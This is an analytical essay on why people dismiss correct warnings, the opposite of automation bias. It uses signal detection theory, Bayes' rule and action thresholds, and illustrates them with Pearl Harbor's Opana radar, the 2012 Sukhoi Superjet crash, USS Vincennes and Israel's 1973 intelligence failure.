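# Disbelief of true warnings: the opposite failure to automation bias

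## What it means to disbelieve a true warning

A true warning is a correct message that a harmful event is coming or under way. Disbelieving one means judging the event less likely than the evidence available at the time justifies. On the morning of 7 December 1941, First Lieutenant Kermit Tyler of the US Army Air Corps took a radar report of many aircraft for friendly planes and answered "Well, don't worry about it", according to the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*. The aircraft were the Japanese force about to bomb Pearl Harbor. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw his computers show five American missiles in flight and correctly told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

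Both officers dismissed a report of an attack. One blundered and the other showed good judgment, but an observer who saw only what they saw could not have told which was which. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing the two cases comes from research on the opposite problem, automation bias.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, credit the term to Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The operator reads the display and stops checking other information. This leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong directions from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave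 no alert (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both omission and commission errors among people using software that alerts prescribers to dangerous prescriptions. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software stayed silent about a real problem, participants overlooked 28.7% more errors than they did with no software. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions. People can therefore be misled by silence as well as by an alarm. An all-clear is a message, or a trusted source's silence, that people take to mean there is no danger.

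In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. Dismissing a machine's true warning is disuse, and so is dismissing its correct all-clear. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result.

Dzindolet and colleagues measured both misuse and disuse in the laboratory. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, roughly half of them with a camouflaged soldier, along with a detection program's verdict on whether a soldier was there. The probability that a participant erred was 0.27 when the program was wrong (misuse) and 0.13 when it was right (disuse), so participants were more likely to err by following a wrong verdict than by ignoring a right one. But in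 related experiments that revealed the verdict only after participants had committed to their own answer, disuse was more common than misuse.

People can underuse a machine for different reasons, which call for different remedies but cannot be told apart from a single rejected recommendation. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the person knows the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative. Advice discounting is giving too little weight to anyone's advice, human or machine, compared with one's own first judgment. Selective adherence is accepting advice that fits one's existing beliefs and rejecting advice that does not.

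Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment* that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, but that the absence of automation bias does not produce aversion, because a well-calibrated person shows neither. They also observe that policy has concentrated on automation bias. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel to mitigate it, and a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons from May 2025 has a similar directive. They attribute this focus partly to current AI errors, which tend to be plausible falsehoods that invite overtrust, and partly to people's tendency to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equivalent.

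### Other ways for a warning to fail

Disbelief is one of several failures that can occur between an enemy's preparations and a defender's response. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses a four-step chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. An intelligence service collects or misses signs of the enemy's action. Analysts interpret the signs rightly or wrongly. Decision-makers then choose whether to act, and if they do, they pick a measure that may or may not help. Disbelief can occur wherever somebody has to judge what a sign means. Four other failures can look like disbelief in hindsight.

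A commander cannot disbelieve a sign that no sensor or spy picked up, but it can be hard to tell whether a sign was missed or misread. The Japanese fleet sailed for Hawaii in radio silence, so American listeners had no transmissions from the carriers to intercept. The naval intelligence officer Edward Layton took the silence as reassuring, because he assumed that the carriers were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model the weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor and conclude that the silence carried considerable information.

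*Someone received the warning and did not pass it on.* On 27 November 1941 the US Navy issued a "war warning". According to Copple, the message never reached the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii because the commanders there had orders to tell as few people as possible, to protect the sources.

A leader can believe a warning and still do nothing. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* counts the President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001, five weeks before the September 11 attacks, among valid warnings that never led to a decision. It attributes such failures mostly to limits on how much policymakers can absorb, decide and carry out, and rarely to the analysis.

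*The response came too late.* Blum and Paté-Cornell count an alert that leaves too little time to respond as a failure, just like an alert that never comes. The time available depends on the type of warning. Strategic warning comes days to months before an attack that an adversary is preparing, while tactical warning means that an attack is about to begin or has begun. A leader who waits for tactical warning before taking a step that needs two days will act too late.

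These failures overlap because warnings pass through several people in most organisations. Tyler's disbelief meant that his superiors got no report, so the failure one rank up was one of transmission. This complicates the political scientist Betts's well-known claim in *Surprise Attack* that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. The claim may well be right for many of the wars Betts studied. But a leader who believed a warning and judged mobilisation too costly or too provocative leaves much the same archival record as one who did not believe it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) goes further and challenges the practice of sorting warnings into plain successes and failures.

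### Why overtrust is not the same as a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to act on a real one. Overtrust leads to false alarms and distrust leads to misses only when the machine reports an attack. Discussions of AI and war often assume that these links always hold.

| | Message: attack | Message: all-clear, or silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Too much trust** | People act on a false alarm, and may strike a country that has not attacked | People accept a false all-clear, and the result is a miss |
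| **Too little trust** | People reject a true warning, and the result is a miss | People reject a true all-clear and act against a danger that does not exist, which can start a war |

Both rows include misses and needless attacks. So a study finding that officers trust a system too much does not show that they are more likely to fire by mistake than to be caught unprepared. That depends on whether the system more often raises false alarms or misses real threats.

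The lower right-hand cell gets the least attention, but there is a real example of it. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Kahn and colleagues (2026) cite this as evidence that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. The crew certainly put too little trust in a correct reading, but that doesn't show they rejected it because it came from a computer. Stress or the expectation of an attack could also explain the error.

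### Hits, misses and the cut-off

Signal detection theory explains why demanding fewer misses and fewer false alarms isn't enough to get both. Suppose a sensor reduces what it detects to one number, the strength of its evidence for an attack. On quiet days this number varies because of noise such as weather, stray reflections and faults. It also varies on attack days, but around a higher average. The simplest model, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, treats both sets of numbers as normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. Someone then has to choose a cut-off above which the alarm sounds. In the terms of the primer in *Beyond detection rate*, an alarm on an attack day is a hit and silence is a miss, while on a quiet day an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

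Suppose the quiet-day average is 0 and the attack-day average is 2, measured in standard deviations. With the cut-off at 1, the alarm sounds on 84% of attack days and 16% of quiet days. Raising the cut-off to 2 reduces false alarms to about 2% of quiet days, but the alarm then sounds on only 50% of attack days.

The sensor itself has not changed. Its sensitivity, usually written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, and analysts recover it from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

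*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations. The result is 1 − (−1) = 2 at the first cut-off and 0 − (−2) = 2 at the second. Only a better sensor or more evidence moves the curves further apart. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best cut-off depends on how bad each error is and how often attacks happen.

The people who read the sensor have their own cut-off. Copple describes a meeting of US military planners who spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and came no closer to agreement. In signal detection terms, a plan that requires unambiguous warning sets a very high cut-off. It leads to fewer embarrassing false alarms but more misses, whether or not the planners notice. Disbelief has the same effect, but the person has set the cut-off higher than the evidence and the consequences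 of error justify.

### How likely is an attack, given an alarm?

Hit and false-alarm rates measure how often a sensor sounds an alarm when the event is already known to be real or not. A leader who hears an alarm has to judge how likely it is to be true. Bayes' rule calculates that probability from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in comparable situations, before considering the warning.

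P(attack | alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a hypothetical system has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the attacks it is built to detect have a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Out of 100,000 occasions, 100 involve an attack, and the system catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, but the system raises an alarm on 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, so the probability of an attack, given an alarm, is about 9%.

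In this example 91% of the alarms are false, even though most engineers would be pleased with the system. Many people find this hard to accept because they take a 1% false-alarm rate to mean that 99% of alarms are true. The rate is the share of occasions when nothing is wrong but the alarm sounds anyway, out of all the occasions when nothing is wrong, and there are a great many of those. An alarm still raises the probability that something is wrong nearly ninetyfold, while silence lowers it from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

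A second alarm from an independent sensor of the same quality would raise the 9% to about 90%, but independence is hard to achieve. If the same reflection can trigger a false missile alarm in both sensors, the second alarm raises the figure much less. This is one reason Blum and Paté-Cornell include dependence between signals in their model.

The probability that the alarm is real is just as sensitive to the base rate. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the same alarm implies a probability of about 1%, and if it is 1 in 100, about 49%. Nobody can read the base rate of nuclear attack from a record of past cases. Partly for this reason, *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief, and it warns that the figures may be fuzzy when there is little evidence. Two officers who assume different base rates can therefore reason correctly from the same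 alarm and reach very different probabilities.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often arise because designers fail to consider the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions. An experiment in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) suggests that false alarms can also reduce trust in signals that indicate safety. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red or green cue to help them. When 95% of the red cues were right, students also trusted the green ones. When only 75% of the red cues were right, they stopped using the green cues as a sign of safety, even though 90% of the green cues were still right.

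The students also gave good cues too little weight. In the groups with the best cues, copying the cue every time would have produced a *d′* of 3.03. Students who combined the cue with what they saw did worse, scoring 2.05 in their first round with cues and 2.39 in their second. This was a laboratory task with small prizes, and half of all the grids contained a target, a far higher rate than that of missile attacks.

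### When a warning justifies an action

A probability of 9% does not settle what to do. For that a leader needs an action threshold, the probability of danger above which a given action is worth its cost:

action threshold = C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

C(false alarm) is how much worse it is to act than to hold back when there is no danger. C(miss) is how much worse it is to hold back than to act when the danger is real. C(miss) therefore includes only the part of the attack's damage that acting would have prevented.

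The formula comes from comparing expected losses. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected loss is *p* × C(miss) from holding back and (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) from acting. The threshold is the value of *p* at which these are equal. Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades to decide when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. This matches the formula above if B is C(miss) and H is C(false alarm). The paper also reports that the thresholds doctors use often differ from the calculated ones, so the formula is a standard for judging decisions but a poor description of how people make them.

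A decision-maker's threshold also shows how much worse they consider one error than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a patient whose threshold for accepting treatment is a 5% risk of disease, which implies that the patient considers a missed disease 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

A head of government who receives the 9% alarm might have two options. One is a minor precaution, such as waking the senior commanders and checking other sensors. If failing to take it before a real attack would be 49 times as bad as taking it for nothing, its threshold is 2%, so 9% is enough. The other option is launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an incoming attack and before it lands. This is irreversible. If launching by mistake would be 19 times as bad as failing to launch in a real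 attack, the threshold is 95%, and the leader should hold fire even after the second independent alarm raises the probability to 90%. The threshold is higher still for a country with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that it expects to survive an attack and be able to retaliate, because failing to launch in a real attack would do it less harm.

A leader who wakes the commanders but launches nothing has not disbelieved the warning. Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds that night that the alarm was real at 50-50, which would have placed him between the 2% and 95% thresholds.

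The case is harder to judge when the leader also skips the minor precaution. This often does reflect disbelief, but even minor precautions can have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Repeated alerts wear out crews and use up training time, and mobilising troops can frighten the other side into attacking. The formula leaves out this last risk because it assumes that acting does not change the probability of danger. A leader who considers these drawbacks might reasonably do nothing when the probability is 9%. A historian therefore needs some evidence of what the leader thought the odds were before calling the inaction disbelief.

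## Correct instrument readings that people explained away

Historians rarely know how likely decision-makers thought a warning was to be true when they dismissed it. Kermit Tyler's case is better documented than most, because he described his thinking under oath less than five weeks after Pearl Harbor. The two radar operators whose report he dismissed also testified, and the transcripts show almost minute by minute how their correct reading led to no action.

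### The contact at Opana

Radar was new to the US Army in 1941. Butowsky's *Early Warnings* lists six mobile sets on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, including one at Opana, near its northern tip. A set gave the direction and distance of aircraft but did not show whether they were friendly or hostile. At an information centre at Fort Shafter, near Honolulu, liaison officers were to compare the radar plots with known flights, and controllers were to send fighters to meet any aircraft that did not match. The Army expected these parts of the system to start working together when war broke out, and in early December they had not yet done so.

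On 27 November Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, ordered the radars to run from 4 to 7 each morning. The Roberts Commission reported that the Army had enough partly trained men to run them around the clock (U.S. Senate, 1942).

Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were on duty at Opana on 7 December. When their shift ended, the truck to breakfast had not arrived, so they left the radar set on to let Elliott, who was new, practise. At 7:02 the largest echo Lockard had ever seen appeared about 136 miles to the north. He suspected a fault, checked the equipment, found nothing wrong and decided that the echo must be a flight of some sort, as he recalled in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*. By Lockard's account, the distance was 132 miles when the men telephoned, though some accounts give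 that figure for the first contact.

Elliott and Lockard nearly didn't phone in the contact. In the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, Elliott recalled that he wanted to report it but Lockard objected because the morning's exercise was over. Lockard gave way after several minutes. Nobody answered the direct line to the plotting table because the plotters had left at 7. Elliott then reached the switchboard operator, Private Joseph McDonald, on the administrative line. McDonald at first thought the place was empty, but then found Tyler, the only officer there.

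By Elliott's account, he called at 7:07 or 7:08, and Tyler spoke to Lockard two or three minutes later. Tyler remembered the conversation at about 7:20. Afterwards Lockard wanted to shut down the radar, but Elliott insisted on continuing. They followed the planes until about 7:40, when echoes from the mountains hid them some 20 miles out, about 15 minutes before the attack began. The two men then took their log back to camp to show it off, because they had never picked up anything so far away.

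### What Tyler knew and what he assumed

Tyler was a fighter pilot in the Army Air Forces, though some accounts describe him as a naval officer. His superiors had sent him to the information centre to learn how it worked, and this was his second shift. "I did not know what my duties were," he told the Roberts Commission. No controller was on duty and no fighters were standing by.

Tyler correctly guessed from the radio that B-17 bombers were due from California, though nobody had told him. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend in the bomber force had once explained that a local station played Hawaiian music without a break when bombers were flying in, so that they could home in on it. Tyler had heard such music while driving to work before 4 that morning. The commission's report, as the U.S. Senate printed it, says that he had "information" that American planes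 might be nearby, which wrongly suggests that he had been briefed.

Tyler's guess was a good one, because a flight of B-17s was due to land at Hickam Field at 8, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kermit A. Tyler dies at 96*. He had a second harmless explanation too, since the Navy kept its movements secret and might have had ships and aircraft to the north.

The direction of the contact fitted the bombers less well, because California lies north-east of Hawaii and the echo was only 3 degrees east of north. Elliott later told Congress that he would have expected planes from San Francisco to arrive on roughly that bearing, and the National WWII Museum also describes the course as almost a direct line from San Francisco. Tyler, however, seems to have noticed the mismatch. He kept the harmless explanation by adding an assumption, telling the commission that he thought the planes were off course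 and "maybe working out some problem".

Half an hour later, shortly before 8, Tyler heard a noise, went outside and saw aircraft over Pearl Harbor. He again explained away what he saw, taking the planes for Navy bombers at practice. Then he heard anti-aircraft fire. He learned what was happening just after 8, when a sergeant telephoned from Wheeler Field and said the airfield was under attack.

### Did Lockard leave out the decisive fact?

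The historian Gordon Prange partly blamed Lockard. In *At Dawn We Slept* (1981) he wrote that Lockard's "one big mistake" was not telling Tyler that the echo showed more than 50 planes. The Army owned so few B-17s that Tyler would then have realised these were something else. Venditta, in *A bum rap for Pearl Harbor radar man Joe Lockard*, put the criticism to Lockard, who replied that he hadn't known how many planes there were, only that he had never seen so large a response. Daniel Martinez, a National Park Service historian, agrees with Prange on the facts. He told the Los Angeles Times that the operators thought there were about 50 planes and never volunteered the number.

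The early testimony favours Lockard. In 1944 he told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that he had given Tyler the direction, distance and apparent size, and had said that the number of planes looked unusually large. He had an obvious interest in remembering it that way, but Tyler also recalled the operator reporting "a large number of aircraft". Elliott told the Joint Committee that the echo was far too big for three or four planes but that he could not have given a definite number.

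So Tyler knew that the formation was large but did not ask how large. Prange has a point to the extent that a figure of 50 might have jolted him. But the figure would have been a guess from a private who had already pressed an officer once. Lockard said he and Elliott went "as far as we thought was reasonably safe in our argument".

### What the inquiries concluded

The Army Pearl Harbor Board blamed Tyler, although both the National WWII Museum and Martinez say that the official inquiries cleared him. In *Critical Period*, a chapter of its 1944 report, the Board called his action "indefensible" and wrote that he should bear the consequences. The Board's criticism doesn't seem to have ended his career, since Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* noted that he had already risen to lieutenant colonel on his combat record. The earlier Roberts Commission was gentler, describing an "inexperienced lieutenant"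 who assumed that the planes were friendly. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the joint committee of Congress used the radar plot as evidence of a failure to communicate intelligence. Butowsky also blames the organisation more than the technology.

The Army board faulted Tyler for deciding for himself whose planes the radar had detected, not for failing to guess that they were Japanese. By his own account, he was there to learn and had no basis for a judgment, so the board reasoned that he should have found somebody who did.

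The action threshold shows why this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. Tyler could have telephoned Major Kenneth Bergquist, the operations officer who had assigned him to the centre. If missing an air raid would be 1,000 times as bad as disturbing a major needlessly on a Sunday, the call was worth making at any probability of a raid above about 0.1%. Tyler could therefore have had good reason to call even if he was almost sure that the planes were B-17s. But he told the commission that he would have called somebody if he had thought they were enemy planes, so he was apparently waiting until he believed it was an attack, when a small chance of one was reason enough to call.

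His estimate of the odds is easier to defend. He had seen the plotting board in use only once before, when it was covered with plots and nothing was wrong. His seniors thought much as he did. According to the report that the U.S. Senate printed, the Army and Navy commanders in Hawaii and their principal staff officers put the chance of an air raid while the fleet was there at practically nil. In the days before the attack, Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet commander, asked his war-plans officer about a surprise air attack, and the officer answered that the Japanese would never make one.

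The Navy also had a warning that morning. Between 6:33 and 6:45 the destroyer USS *Ward* and a patrol plane attacked and sank a small submarine off Pearl Harbor. The report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12, within minutes of the call from Opana. The Navy had not yet assigned liaison officers to the information centre, and nobody put the two independent reports together. Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor intelligence covers the many other signs that officials held separately.

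### What the lost time was worth

Between 35 and 45 minutes passed from Tyler's conversation with Lockard to the first bombs, depending on whose clock is right. General Short testified that there would not have been enough time to get the fighters into the air, but there would have been enough to disperse them, and that it "would have made a great difference in the loss". He said crews would have been ready to respond in "split seconds instead of minutes". The board agreed that a warning might have reduced the losses very greatly.

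Short was hardly a neutral witness, because blaming Tyler's error drew attention away from his own decisions. Those decisions had already made any warning much less useful. On 27 November he had chosen the lowest of three levels of alert, which guarded against sabotage and assumed no threat from outside. Under it the Army parked its aircraft wing to wing, which made them easy to guard but also easy to bomb. The commander of the coast artillery, Major General Henry Burgin, said that it would take "from a few minutes to six hours" to get all the guns into position and firing. According to Time, only half the anti-aircraft guns had ammunition at hand, partly because the ordnance department did not want the ammunition to get dirty.

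The fleet might have gained more from a warning. The Roberts Commission found that the ships in harbour had anti-aircraft crews ready for instant defence and 96% of their enlisted men aboard. Torpedoes dropped from aircraft did most of the damage to those ships, so a few minutes' notice for the gunners could have mattered. But the warning would first have had to get from a trainee at an Army telephone to the Navy, through a system with no naval liaison officer. That might have taken perhaps a third of the warning time, though nobody has any real basis for a figure. Claims that one telephone call would have stopped the attack are certainly too strong.

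### A correct reading of the wrong planes

The testimony about Opana doesn't support the common account that the men distrusted a new machine. Lockard briefly suspected the radar, but he tested it and changed his mind. Tyler seems never to have doubted that a large formation was approaching. He was wrong about whose planes they were, which the radar could not show. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* quotes his later explanation: "The problem was, we had no identification people on staff yet."

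A trained controller or a naval liaison officer might have changed Tyler's decision. More trust in the radar would not have changed it, and neither would a better radar set, unless the set could also identify aircraft.

The 2012 crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100 is a much purer case of disbelieving an instrument. On 9 May the aircraft left Jakarta on a demonstration flight and flew into Mount Salak, a volcano in West Java, killing all 45 people on board. It carried a terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm when the aircraft is about to hit it. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the first alarm sounded 38 seconds before impact and that more followed. The captain assumed that the map database was wrong and switched the warnings off. The investigators' simulations showed that the crew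 could have avoided the crash by pulling up as late as 24 seconds after the first alarm.

The captain's theory had some basis. A system that relies on a stored map will raise false alarms if the map is wrong, and according to the committee the crew did not know that there were mountains nearby. To a pilot who believes the ground below is low, a terrain alarm looks like a database error. A long conversation unrelated to the flight had also distracted the crew, and the radar system at Jakarta had no working alarm for aircraft flying too low in that area, so no controller warned them.

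Lockard and the captain both began by suspecting that the equipment was faulty. Lockard had time to investigate and the captain had only seconds, but the captain could climb without investigating. If the alarm had been false, climbing would have used a little fuel and caused some embarrassment in front of the guests. As with Tyler's telephone call, even a small chance that the warning was true justified acting, so the captain should have climbed even if he thought the alarm was probably false. There is also little sign of algorithm aversion here. He rejected the warning because he thought he knew what was wrong with this particular system, not because it came from a computer.

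### USS *Vincennes*: the hostile explanation

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had concluded that the aircraft was hostile.

They had reasons to expect an attack. Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 brief that the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, that intelligence had pointed to an assault that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

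Accounts of the shootdown disagree about how much Aegis, the ship's combat system, got right. Kahn and colleagues write that it worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports most of this account. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code, and the investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. Aegis supplied correct data that pointed to an airliner, but the crew had to determine the type of aircraft. Even the automatic identification functions that Kahn and colleagues describe only sort contacts into categories such as friend, unknown and hostile.

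One operator also briefly read a military transponder code and wrongly associated it with the approaching aircraft. Flight 655 had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The investigators thought the signal had probably come from another plane on the ground there, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airport's range as the airliner flew on. After that report, men in the control room began to describe an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The investigation called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that under stress, the men unconsciously distorted the readings to fit the attack they expected.

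This makes it hard to count the shootdown as a case of people distrusting a machine. The crew believed a misleading electronic reading because it fitted what they expected, and disregarded others that were correct. This selective adherence would have produced the same error even if every reading had come from a human lookout. Navy doctrine may have added to the problem. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual according to which identification equipment might be malfunctioning and, if time was short and no correct response came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". But the manual dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier.

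### Ready explanations and missing checks

Tyler, the Superjet's captain and the *Vincennes* crew each had an explanation before the decisive reading arrived, or within moments of it. Each explanation also had some truth in it, which made it harder to give up. B-17s were on their way to Oahu, terrain databases do contain errors, and Iran flew F-14s. Tyler only had to remember the music on the radio, whereas a person who has to invent a reason for ignoring an alarm may notice the effort.

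None of them then looked for evidence that would have shown which explanation was right. Tyler could have asked how many planes there were, since a few dozen B-17s would have been hard to believe. The Superjet's crew could have climbed first and consulted a chart afterwards. On the *Vincennes*, an officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody then established whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, though the ship's own displays showed the correct altitudes.

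Lack of time explains these errors less than it seems to. The Superjet's captain had 38 seconds and the captain of the *Vincennes* had a few minutes, but Tyler had more than half an hour. He spent it waiting for his relief because he had accepted a harmless explanation and saw no reason to hurry. Time pressure mattered more on the *Vincennes*, since a real attacker would have come closer with every minute of checking, and the ship might then have been unable to defend itself. The captain could not wait until he was sure, but reading the altitude again would have taken only a few seconds.

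## A fixed theory that absorbs the evidence: Israel in 1973 and 2023

Israeli military intelligence held on to a harmless explanation for years, compared with less than an hour for Kermit Tyler, and did so against much better evidence. Egypt and Syria jointly attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. Israel's intelligence services had been collecting signs of the attack for weeks, but Israel began to call up its reserves only that morning. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

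### The Concept

Israelis call this explanation "the Concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, it had two parts: Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would attack only together with Egypt. Copple adds that Egypt would also need enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back deep into Egypt. Egypt had not acquired these weapons by October 1973, so anyone who accepted the Concept expected no war.

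The theory was reasonable when analysts formed it. It rested on good secret sources and described what Egypt's leaders thought they needed for a large war to retake Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967. But during 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war. His army would seize limited territory in Sinai under the protection of its air defences, and the shock would start a political process to recover the rest. This plan didn't need long-range bombers. Zvi Zamir, who headed the foreign intelligence service Mossad, later claimed to have reported the change. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it and kept watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign. Because the second part of the Concept depended on the first, his mistake about Egypt also led analysts to discount the evidence from Syria.

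### How analysts explained each sign

Egypt had held an exercise near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, partly to get Israel used to seeing troops there. When Egyptian forces gathered in autumn 1973, Israeli analysts thought it was the same exercise and that the Syrian build-up was defensive. Both interpretations had precedents, but the Agranat Commission noted that the deployment was larger than any before it.

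About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise. On 4 October it announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israeli analysts took this as a sign that the exercise was ending, since a country about to attack would be unlikely to send soldiers home. But Egypt could announce a release without carrying it out, and a country planning a surprise attack has more reason to make such an announcement than one that is only training, so the announcement should have changed the analysts' estimate of the odds of war very little.

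On the night of 4 October Israel intercepted messages showing that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. An exercise in Egypt could not account for their departure. Zeira later testified that the news troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. The commission found that his branch's confidence began to weaken the next morning, yet the branch's summary still put the probability of war at "low" or even "lower than low".

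King Hussein of Jordan personally warned Prime Minister Golda Meir weeks before the war, but Israel did not mobilise. The last warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser and a close aide to Sadat, who was spying for Mossad. Marwan met Zamir in London on the night of 5 October and told him that there was a 99% chance of war the next day, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel*, which reports on transcripts that Mossad released in 2023. At about 4:30 in the morning Zeira told the army to expect an attack at 18:00, and Meir ordered a full mobilisation. The attack came at about 14:00. Israel's leaders had discounted a dozen ordinary signs before they believed this exceptional source, with fewer than ten hours left. Even that morning, Zeira's research department still upheld the Concept in a document.

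Some officers read the same signs correctly. On 1 and 3 October Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, gave his superior, David Gedalia, documents on Egypt's preparations for war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Gedalia accepted the Concept and disregarded the documents. Naval intelligence also concluded that Egypt was preparing for war, and Northern Command's intelligence staff concluded the same about Syria. These officers saw less of the most secret material than Zeira's analysts did. That may have helped them, since they had to work out the enemy's intentions from what its ships and troops were doing.

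### The false alarm of May 1973

Marwan had also been among the sources who warned in the spring that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army for war, in an alert called Blue-White. Zeira, who had been in his post for about six months, judged war unlikely. Egypt did not attack that May, and both Zeira's standing and confidence in the Concept rose.

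But the lack of an attack in May was weak evidence for the theory. Suppose a leader gave the Concept a 50% chance of being true, and thought that if it was false, there was a 20% chance of an attack that month. By Bayes' rule, a month without an attack should raise the leader's confidence in the Concept only from 50% to about 56%. If Israel's preparations helped to deter Egypt, the increase should be even smaller. Yet by October, Elazar would have had to overrule the man who had been right in May, on evidence that looked much like May's.

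### The promise of warning and the silent devices

Most of Israel's army were reservists, so its defence depended on having time to call them up. Planners assumed that Egypt's preparations would give them 48 hours of unambiguous warning. The director of military intelligence had promised warning in time for an orderly mobilisation, but the Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Because the army trusted his promise, it had no detailed plan for the regular troops to hold both fronts alone.

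Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection", and Zeira told the commission that they were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. But after June 1973 the army used them only for tests of a few hours every few weeks, for fear that Egypt would find them. Only Zeira could order their use, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. Declassified testimony in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* revealed that Menachem Digli, who ran the intelligence corps' collection department, repeatedly asked Zeira to switch them on, and Zeira refused. Critics say he refused because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to risk the devices. If so, his belief in the Concept kept him from using the one test that he had said could refute it.

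Dayan and Elazar wrongly thought the devices were on and had picked up nothing, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), which summarises research by the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph. Suppose Elazar put the chance of war at 20% and expected working devices to detect preparations for it nine times out of ten, with no false alarms. Silence would then lower his estimate to about 2%. But the devices were off, so their silence was no evidence and he should have stayed at 20%, which is probably enough to justify calling up some reserves.

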